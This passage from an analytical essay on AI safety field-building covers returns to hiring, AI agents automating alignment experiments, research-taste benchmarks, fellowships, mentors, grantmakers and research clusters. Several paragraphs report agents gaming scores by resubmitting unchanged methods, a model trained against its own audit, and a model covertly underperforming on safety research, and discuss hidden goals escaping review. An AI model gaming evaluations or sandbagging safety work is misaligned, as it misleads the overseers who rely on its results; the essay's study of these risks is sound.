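Returns can diminish for other reasons. Newcomers may repeat what others are already doing, or find that their predecessors have taken the most promising problems. Experienced researchers also have less time for each person they supervise. A toy formula puts all of this into one number:

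output = N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly output grows as researchers are added. At λ = 1, each new researcher adds as much output as the last. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by the square root of 2, a 41% rise.

| λ | Output if staff double | Output if staff grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100% | 10 times |
| 0.75 | +68% | 5.6 times |
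| 0.5 | +41% | 3.2 times |
| 0.25 | +19% | 1.8 times |

If technical staff grow by 30% a year, output grows by 30% a year at λ = 1 but only 14% at λ = 0.5. After five years, output would be 3.7 times its starting level at λ = 1 and 1.9 times at λ = 0.5.

There is no good estimate of λ for alignment research, and there is a reasonable objection to assuming that it is low. If a field has many untried directions, a new researcher can take one without duplicating anyone's work. Early recruits may even make each other more productive, since the first person in a speciality has nobody to check their proofs until a second person joins. Agent foundations produces only a handful of conference papers a year, so it could surely absorb more people before they started duplicating each other's work.

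The formula can accommodate this if it applies to each direction separately. Suppose 600 people work in three equally good directions, 200 in each, and λ is 0.5. Their output is 3 × √200, or about 42 units. If the same people are spread over six directions, 100 in each, output rises to 6 × √100, or 60 units. That is a 41% gain, the same as from doubling the staff in the original three directions. But the three new directions have to be as good as the old ones, and people may have had a reason for not working on them.

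So the objection holds only if newcomers go to the empty directions. Christiano's grouping of most current work into three families, each with a shared way of failing, suggests that many of them don't. For a newcomer who joins the tenth team on a popular problem, a λ well below 1 seems right for measuring the gain.

### AI systems that do research

Both the law and the formula assume that people do the research. In November 2026 OpenAI judged that, relative to 2024, its model GPT-6.2 Astra had the same effect as giving each of its researchers a highly capable research engineer as an assistant (quoted in ptd, 2026, *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*). If this is taken literally, a safety team of 15 at OpenAI now has the equivalent of 15 more engineers, whom no headcount includes. Other employers may gain less. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own everyday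 work and reported that none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests more directly whether AI agents can do a whole piece of alignment research by themselves. It covers ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small open model.

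Each agent began with a shared survey of earlier research. It proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the score and code for the other four to build on. The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to 100% that the method closed, so an improvement from 60% to 70% scored a quarter. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several benchmarks using their geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. They disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they didn't let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

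For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The 30 resulting ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and they took 6.4 hours on average to do so. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost roughly $130, not counting the GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

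Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The agents saw their scores and tried again, while the researchers got one attempt and no feedback. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which overstates how good it was because some of the highest scores are partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. People usually fix such faults on the second try.

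Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which is harder to explain away than the first comparison. But the agents still had human help. All of them read a survey of the literature that people had written. People had also decided which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them properly, and those decisions arguably required most of the judgement.

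The agents also tried fewer distinct approaches than one might expect from 150 attempts. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already common in the literature. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little work, although Sonnet 5 trained the model against the same audit that produced the score.

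### Can the agents judge what is worth doing?

Researchers often use the word "taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two on eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tasks come from AI research in general, not just alignment.

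Jaffe and Sherburn split each project between two agents to separate taste from programming skill. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 GPU hours. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

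A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost ($282 a run against $9,123). Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

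Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality, and found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions or in any of the human ones. The result therefore doesn't show that only people can invent. A well-defined task with forty GPU hours of compute probably rarely leads to inventions.

The models did have weaknesses that matter for research. The best human experts first repeated runs to measure how much the results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but this result deserves the most attention because alignment researchers seldom have a reliable score to aim at.

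TasteVal did not cover picking the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice in 77% of these comparisons. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%.

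With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability evidently isn't enough to produce this kind of agreement.

It is less clear whether agreement is the same as good judgement, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering, which suggests that even experienced people often disagree about what is promising. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* added that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The low scores show that current models can't stand in for a panel of safety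 researchers, whether or not the panel is right.

### Errors that reviewers miss

If models could do everything except judge research, people might let them produce it and then review it themselves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. Before deploying a new model, people need an overall estimate of how likely it is to be pursuing a hidden goal, and that estimate could be falsely reassuring.

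Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. Examples are deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a large, dangerous one, and combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions. A system trained on such tasks using human approval learns to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose of the test to the model being examined.

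A hypothetical example shows why shared assumptions matter. Suppose ten studies look for a hidden goal, and each has a 50% chance of missing one that is there. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the goal. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 1 in 10. Someone who treats the studies as independent will underestimate that chance by a factor of about 100, even if every study reported its results accurately.

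Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too, and give the example of nineteenth-century physicists who believed in the luminiferous aether. Experiments eventually exposed that error. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't count on this, because the experiment that exposes an error may be the deployment of a misaligned system. Agents also have more in common than people do, since a thousand copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. They add a lot of labour but little independence, so it would be a mistake to count them as a thousand researchers.

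The argument is mostly theoretical, and it is weakest where errors are easy to expose. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks because errors are easy to expose there. Using models from several companies would also remove some of the shared blind spots, though not those that come from common training data or from the human reviewers. The assumption of no sabotage may be too optimistic. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found this model did less of the work when it took a task to be safety research.

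### How many people, and with which skills

Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four of judgement (choosing the question, interpreting results, deciding whether to believe them) and six of everything else. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, those six weeks shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 weeks. The speed-up is

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2

A tenfold gain on most of the work therefore makes the whole project only about 2.2 times as fast. A hundredfold gain on the same tasks would raise the speed-up to just under 2.5, and no improvement in those tasks could take it past 2.5, because the four weeks of judgement remain. Halving the judgement time while keeping the tenfold gain would raise the speed-up from 2.2 to 3.8.

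For a field of 600 people, a 2.2-fold speed-up is equivalent to about three years of growing the staff by 30% a year, and it may be worth more. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that running experiments faster isn't interchangeable with running more of them at once, because a researcher who gets results sooner can learn from each one before designing the next. Extra staff mostly add simultaneous work.

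One can conclude from this that people will matter less. Agents already do well-specified alignment experiments for a few dollars an hour, and in the work of Chen and colleagues they gained nothing from starting with an experienced researcher's idea. If models' skill at designing experiments keeps doubling every three months, a person who starts a three-year training programme today may find the job gone by the time they finish. On this view, a funder with a fixed budget should buy more computing time and hire fewer people. Some groups are already moving that way. Resolution, for example, has made automation central to its plans.

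The same arithmetic suggests that people with good judgement become more valuable. In the example, judgement grows from 40% of the project's time to 87%, so it becomes the main limit on the project's speed. An experienced researcher who could direct one project can now direct two, so a shortage of such people holds back more research. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, projects will also need more judgement, because agents produce more work to check and their errors are harder to see. If agents save six weeks of coding but add three weeks of checking, the net saving is only three weeks.

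For the next year or two, the second view looks stronger for research without a reliable score, and the first for research that has one. That suggests the field will need fewer new people whose main skill is running experiments that others designed, and more who can decide what to measure, notice when a good score is meaningless, and work out which results depend on the same assumption. Theorists may also be more in demand, since readers don't have to trust the author of a proof as much when a computer can check it, although people still have to decide whether the theorem is about the right thing.

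How long this lasts depends on whether models learn to choose problems as quickly as they have learned to design experiments, and there is no sign of that yet in the TASTE results. Hiring only for judgement is also a problem, because researchers have mostly acquired it by spending years on experiments under someone who already had it, and those experiments are the work that agents now do most cheaply. A group that stops hiring juniors will save money immediately, but later it may have nobody new who can tell when the agents are wrong.

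## How fast the field can take in newcomers and money

Few people can tell when the agents are wrong, and they are mostly the same people who train newcomers. This limits the field's absorptive capacity, the rate at which it can turn new people and money into useful research. Development economists use the same term for the amount of aid a country can spend well. A newcomer needs a supervisor, an employer and a funder who has had time to read the proposal. None of these can easily replace the others, so doubling the funding does little for someone who can't find a supervisor.

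Funding has grown very fast. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year in salary, computing and overheads, $1 billion would pay for about 3,300 people, three times as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. The comparison is rough, because much of the money goes to other things, such as courses and policy campaigns, but it suggests that something other than money is limiting the field as a whole.

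### Fellows and jobs

Most newcomers to technical research now start with a fellowship, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish one in 2026. MATS, the best-known programme, has added a third yearly cohort, whose fellows get $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026).

Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) gives somewhat higher rates of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones, but only 1.6% for Anthropic's. Pivotal Research reports about 3% for its own fellowship and 1–5% for similar programmes. An applicant's overall chances are better because people apply to several programmes. Five applications at 3% each would give a 14% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent, but they aren't, because the programmes look for much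 the same things.

Some programmes get thousands of applications per round, so reviewers have little time for each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. The programmes must be turning away many people who would have done good work. Yet several of them admit fewer people than they have room for, evidently because they don't find enough applicants they trust.

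MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. In a hand count of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, a similar share worked in AI safety, but the person who did the count worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye whose work qualified. MATS is also unusually prestigious. Short or remote programmes, and those that admit people with little interest in the field's goals, probably place a smaller share of their participants.

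The 80% figure is hard to believe for the fellows of 2026. It would mean that 1,600 to 2,000 people join the field in one year. If there are about 800 technical staff and their number grows by 25–35% a year, there will be only 200 to 280 new technical jobs. Even if the lists miss more than half the field and there are 2,000 staff, growth at that rate would create only 500 to 700. Some of the other fellows will take governance jobs or go back to their degrees. Some are also counted more than once, because about a fifth of the alumni in the hand count had done more than one fellowship. But unless employers start hiring much faster, most of this year's fellows won't get a permanent job in technical research soon.

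### Mentors and research managers

If each mentor takes three fellows a year, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need about 670 to 830 mentors, more than the 620 technical FTEs that McAleese counted in 2025. The number of mentors needed depends heavily on how many fellows each one takes. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. An earlier MATS job notice described cohorts of over 100 fellows and over 50 mentors, or about two fellows per mentor, with at least three cohorts a year.

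| Fellows per mentor in a year | Mentors for 2,000 fellows | Mentors for 2,500 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (summer 2026 ratio, one cohort a year) | 1,667 | 2,083 |
| 3 | 667 | 833 |
| 6 (two per cohort, three cohorts a year) | 333 | 417 |

Some assumptions make the problem look worse than it is. If 500 of the fellows work on policy and each mentor takes three fellows, the number of technical mentors needed falls to between 500 and 667. Some of the people missing from McAleese's count also mentor, and recent alumni can supervise beginners.

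Mentoring also takes up little of the field's time in total. At three hours a week for twelve weeks, each fellow needs 36 hours of a mentor's time. For all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, that comes to 72,000 to 90,000 hours, or 40 to 50 full-time jobs. But only some researchers can mentor well. If a quarter of the 620 could, there would be 155 mentors with 13 to 16 fellows each, and each mentor would spend roughly a quarter to a third of the year on supervision. These mentors are also the people whose own research the field most needs.

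The shortage of supervisors also affects hiring after a fellowship. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They told him that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore choose people who need almost no supervision. To avoid a bad hire, they put most weight on having worked with the candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. Ordinary academic references count for little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

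That makes fellowships valuable as long job interviews, though some interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials designed purely for hiring, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Despite the general shortage, Teichman also found that some large organisations had people free to supervise new staff but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

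His report summarises impressions from interviews, and hiring managers may blame a shortage of good people for what is partly their own caution. But BlueDot heard much the same from the more than ten hiring managers it talked to for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks.

Research managers can help each mentor take on more fellows by keeping projects on schedule, coaching fellows and handling whatever doesn't need the mentor's expertise. If a manager takes over half the supervision, a mentor can take six fellows a year in the time that three would otherwise take. A good research manager needn't be an outstanding researcher, so hiring one doesn't have to take a scientist away from research. But research managers are among the hardest staff to find.

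Ryan Kidd of MATS called people of this kind "amplifiers" on the podcast *Into AI Safety* and said that training more of them was the easiest improvement the field could make. MATS had introduced the term in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which drew on 31 interviews and found that organisations of 10 to 30 people prioritised both amplifiers and researchers who run experiments. Smaller teams needed amplifiers less, presumably because a founder can still manage everyone.

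### Operations staff and founders

A growing organisation needs people to run its payroll, contracts, recruitment and offices. Finance and legal staff can come from any industry, but programme managers usually need to know the field. Senior posts, such as head of operations or chief of staff, are the hardest to fill. Without a good head of operations, an organisation may be unable to add researchers even when it has the money and the mentors.

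These jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, but few have both management experience and a background in AI safety. Employers tend to choose between committed juniors and experienced managers who are new to the field. Fellowships don't help much because they select for research skill, as *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025) complains. A commenter on that piece suggested a fellowship for operations staff, with one central hiring round and placements at several organisations. MATS has taken a step in that direction by including a track for founders and field-builders in its autumn 2026 cohort.

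It is less clear that founders are scarce. No figures seem to exist on how many people try to start organisations, how many succeed or how many incubators lack good candidates. The case for a shortage rests mostly on incentives. In most industries the chief executive has more money and status than the specialists, but in AI safety a founder takes on more risk than a researcher for little extra reward. Researchers also sometimes become directors out of duty when nobody else will, so an organisation can have a director and still lack a suitable leader. But so many of the organisations in McAleese's 2025 count were new that founders can't be very scarce. The field may instead be short of people who can run an organisation with more than ten employees.

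### Grantmakers

A grantmaker decides which projects a funder pays for. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that AI safety has 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent grantmakers worldwide. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. Including managers and advisers would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. If funders give away $1 billion a year in total, each of the 30 to 60 grantmakers handles an average of $17 million to $33 million.

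Hazell regularly saw promising proposals at Coefficient wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them. He spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that one fewer hire usually means the money goes unspent for another year. Coefficient had closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff time for designing new projects and finding people to run them, which takes far more hours per dollar.

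Coefficient's programme staff working on global catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26–36% a year, according to Hazell's comparison of old staff lists. Its AI safety spending is due to grow by about 2.5 times in 2026 alone. Faster hiring is possible, though. Another funder, Longview Philanthropy, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient tripled its technical AI safety team in about the same time.

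Scott Alexander, a blogger and occasional temporary grantmaker, was unconvinced, and in a comment under Muehlhauser's post he named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use immediately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him for a month or two to give millions to organisations that look good and underfunded. He argued that either this is easy and works, in which case Coefficient could do it too, or it is hard and the Fund is doing harm.

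Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want other donors to depend less on Coefficient. It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Or Coefficient may have funded it recently and not had time to look again. He added that most of the new staff's time would probably go into strategy and finding founders, which the Fund's temporary grantmakers don't do.

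Only the lack of time comes from a shortage of grantmakers. More staff won't get a project funded if it falls below Coefficient's standard, and an organisation trying to diversify its funding needs different donors. Alexander is probably right that a funder short of staff could give more to organisations it already knows, with lighter checks, but this wouldn't create the organisations that Muehlhauser thinks are missing. Muehlhauser argues that grantmakers can partly make up for a shortage of founders by spending longer looking for them, often outside their own networks.

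Both Coefficient posts were also appeals for applicants, and Coefficient sets the hiring standard that keeps its teams small. Hazell said Coefficient has little trouble attracting bright young people but struggles to find people with six or more years' experience who can manage others. He also thought it had probably hired too slowly. Muehlhauser disagreed about experience and gave four examples of colleagues who were hired early in their careers and moved a great deal of money. A commenter noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

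### Is talent the limit?

People in the field often say that it is short of talent. This is more plausible if they mean that too few people can work without supervision than if they mean that too few capable people want to work on AI safety, since so many apply. A commenter under *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) mentioned 300 to 500 applicants for each job and called this a failure of the job market, in which skilled people give up and find work elsewhere. If the shortage is of people who can work unsupervised, an organisation with more money could expand if it could hire experienced people from outside the field.

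Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there*, searched IT consultancies for people with research-level skill in machine learning. In the summer of 2025 they screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning consulting, with about 3.3 million employees in total. They then used keyword filters and language models to find LinkedIn profiles that showed this level of skill. Their central estimate was 1,121 people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. About four fifths of them worked at 81 firms, and 126 firms seemed to have none.

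The interval is wide because the final estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction for false positives. Schons and colleagues tested their method on 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand. It found 79% of the qualified people and correctly rejected 92.6% of the others. If it wrongly accepts 7.4% of 3.3 million people, it produces about 240,000 false positives. A version of the method also counted only 9 machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, which Schons and colleagues acknowledged was implausible.

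Their practical test is more useful. They approached 97 companies, some outside the group of 403, and 20 applied. Eight did a three-day trial, paid or free, that required them to build a method for removing knowledge from a language model in stages and add it to an existing set of tests. Three firms scored above 90% and received a recommendation, two received a conditional one, and three failed. The firms that charged asked for between $45 and $350 an hour.

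With only eight firms, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and these firms had chosen to apply. But the trial shows that some consultancies can do demanding technical work at short notice. They would ease a shortage of engineers more than a shortage of mentors, because even the competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set goals and direct the research.

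AI agents are also a cheaper substitute now than they were at the time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30–40% on the same task, but both date from mid-2025. Before hiring a consultancy at $200 an hour, a funder should check whether a current agent can do the job for a few dollars an hour.

### Moving established scientists

Senior scientists in neighbouring fields could also become supervisors. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers, measured how much money it takes to get scientists to change research topics. Myers used data on grant competitions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. He knew how much money was available in each competition, who applied, and how close each scientist's past work was to the topic. If scientists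 apply to work on a more distant topic only when more money is available, their choices show how much money makes up for the trouble of changing direction.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in grant money in return for changing their research by 30%, which is more than any of the common NIH grants provides. The topic mattered far more than the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

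Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four or five years. A funder shouldn't expect one grant to turn biologists into permanent alignment researchers.

There are reasons to be less gloomy about alignment. The $4 million is a grant for a laboratory's work, so the funder gets research in return. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost. And a machine learning professor who already studies robustness may have less far to move than most of the scientists in his data. The finding about similarity implies that funders should start with such professors rather than the most famous scientists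 they can persuade.

Younger people are much cheaper to recruit. For $4 million, a funder could pay the stipends and computing costs of about 130 MATS fellows for ten weeks, not counting housing, travel or staff. But newcomers from other fields tend to struggle. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who changed fields were also less likely to be admitted to PhD programmes, even though they didn't yet have a reputation to lose. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work.

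The admissions penalty shrank by about three quarters when one of the applicant's referees published in the new field. This is only suggestive, since applicants with such referees may differ in other ways, but it fits what Teichman heard about hiring, where a recommendation from a known safety researcher counted for more than credentials. Introducing experienced outsiders to someone who can vouch for them may be an easy way to bring in senior people, though it again takes up the time of people already in the field.

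### Spend now or build capacity first?

If these shortages are real, a donor could reasonably wait until there are more mentors and grantmakers to use the money well. One donor argued against waiting in December 2025, before Anthropic's share offering, while deciding how much to give that year. Suppose a charity will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. Giving it all now provides $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. Splitting it equally between the two years provides $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to the charity's budget if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

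If each percentage increase in a charity's budget does about the same amount of good, giving early is nearly nine times as valuable as giving later. The advantage could be larger, because organisations take time to grow, and a charity that hires managers this year will be better able to use $10 million next year. This is a reason for donors to favour grants that prepare organisations to use more money later.

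The argument depends on the inflow arriving and going to the same kind of work. A company can fail, its staff can change their minds, and newly rich people may give more slowly than they planned. Large funders also complicate the argument, because if they had foreseen the inflow perfectly, they would already have moved money from later years to earlier ones until an extra dollar did equal good in both. But they would have needed enough grantmakers to spend it, and Coefficient evidently didn't have them.

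People who want to build capacity before expanding worry about quality. If an organisation doubles its staff but has supervisors for only half of the newcomers, the rest may produce weak research that experienced people then have to check. Research managers and heads of operations could prevent this, but they take time to find, whatever the budget. Muehlhauser favours hurrying because many staff at AI companies expect AI to automate all AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a grant delayed by a year could come too late to matter.

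Much of the disagreement about how fast to spend goes away when each type of spending is considered separately. Spending quickly on managers, grantmakers and supervisors' time builds the field's capacity, but quickly funding more fellowship places is harder to defend while existing fellows outnumber the jobs.

The time available also affects which newcomers are worth training. If a senior researcher spends a fifth of a year training someone who will then do half as much useful research as the senior would, the field recovers the lost time about five months after the newcomer becomes productive. An experienced engineer who needs three months to learn the field would therefore make up the time within a year, but an undergraduate who needs three years would not yet be productive if agents take over the work in two.

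## What researchers gain from working in the same place

Employers in this field mostly hire people whom a trusted researcher can vouch for, so newcomers benefit from living near those researchers. This is one small part of agglomeration, in which people in the same line of work become more productive by being located together. In the classic description, from 1890, the economist Alfred Marshall wrote that where many people practise the same trade, its mysteries are "as it were in the air", and one person's new idea soon leads others to more.

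The argument for gathering alignment researchers in a hub has four premises:

1. Ideas pass between people faster when they meet in person.
2. A dense job market matches people to work that suits them.
3. Being near AI companies brings knowledge and access.
4. These gains are worth more than the extra cost of an expensive city.

All four have to hold for the argument to work as it stands, but some are much better supported than others.

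### Do ideas pass faster in person?

Scientists who work in the same city seem to have more original ideas together, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared onsite teams, whose members were all in one city, with remote teams, whose members were in two or more. They used 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patents filed between 1976 and 2020, and scored how far each had displaced earlier work. A paper probably replaced the work in its reference list if later papers cite it without citing that work, and probably built on that work if they cite both. Scores run from −1 to 1, and Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA gets 0.96.

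Among papers by teams in one city, 28% scored above zero, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55%. But remote teams also differ in field, size, period and membership. After Lin and colleagues controlled for these and a few other differences, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5% for papers and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents, a relative loss of only 3–4%. Papers by distant teams also got more citations in their first five years, so someone who judges research by citations could conclude that distance helps.

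The division of labour changed more than the results did. Lin and colleagues used statements of what each author contributed to 89,575 papers in four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. When the same scientist went from an onsite team to a remote one, the chance that they helped to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance that they performed experiments hardly changed (42% to 43%). Distance most reduced scientists' involvement in conceiving research, which matters more as AI agents take over the experiments.

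Junior researchers lost the most from working remotely. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation records conceived the research together 33% of the time, but only 23% of the time if one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In onsite teams, the figure was about 34% regardless of the difference in citations. Distance may not be the only cause, since a senior scientist might look for a distant collaborator to run an experiment that nobody nearby can. Still, a newcomer who joins a project from another city will probably be given tasks more often than a chance to help conceive the research.

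### Neighbours who don't work together

Marshall's claim was broader, since secrets "in the air" should also help people who never work together. The best-known modern evidence for this is *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest clusters held 69% of the country's inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology.

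Moretti found that inventors produced more patents in cities with more inventors in their field. The elasticity was 0.0676, so doubling the size of a cluster was associated with 4.8% more patents per inventor (2 to the power 0.0676 is 1.048), and a tenfold increase with 17% more. Moretti concluded that the larger cluster caused the increase.

That conclusion now looks doubtful. In a comment on Moretti's paper, Wiebe (2026) rechecked the two tests meant to establish causation. The first was supposed to follow inventors before and after they moved, but Moretti's model didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. The second used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to isolate growth unrelated to local conditions such as subsidies, but the data weren't sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's numbers from another's. When Wiebe corrected each test, the effect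 was no longer statistically significant.

The correlation remains, but it could be because promising inventors move to big clusters. Wiebe allows that errors in recording who moved might have hidden a real effect in the first test. He also found that patents from larger clusters were of lower quality, judged by citations, whereas Moretti had reported the opposite. The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper, published Wiebe's comment in July 2026. Wiebe explains in *Moretti replication published in AER* (2026) that Coefficient Giving, alignment's largest funder, had hired him to extend the paper because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind its funding for housing policy. The mistake was therefore already affecting the funder's decisions, though in a different programme from alignment.

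Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, found a better way to separate cause from selection. Top earners sometimes move to avoid state income tax. If New Jersey raises its tax, some of its inventors may go to California even though nothing about research in California has changed. Murata and Nakajima used such tax differences to predict where top inventors would go, then checked whether other inventors at the destination patented more. They defined top inventors as those in the top 5% for patents over the previous ten years, and found 9,178 moves by top inventors between 1977 and 2009.

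One extra arrival raised the patents of local inventors by 6%. The gain was 4% among inventors who had never shared an employer or a patent with the newcomer, and this measure is much closer to what Marshall meant. The 6% figure can't be right everywhere, though. Local inventors around Santa Clara, the busiest area in the data, applied for about 4,300 patents a year, so a 6% gain would mean about 260 more for each arrival. In an average area, with 86 patents a year, it would mean about five more, which is still a lot for one person but possible for someone who starts a laboratory.

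### Colleagues who disappeared

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) examines what happens when scientists lose their colleagues. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Within two years 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians had lost their posts. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how productive the remaining staff were. Waldinger tracked the remaining scientists at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938.

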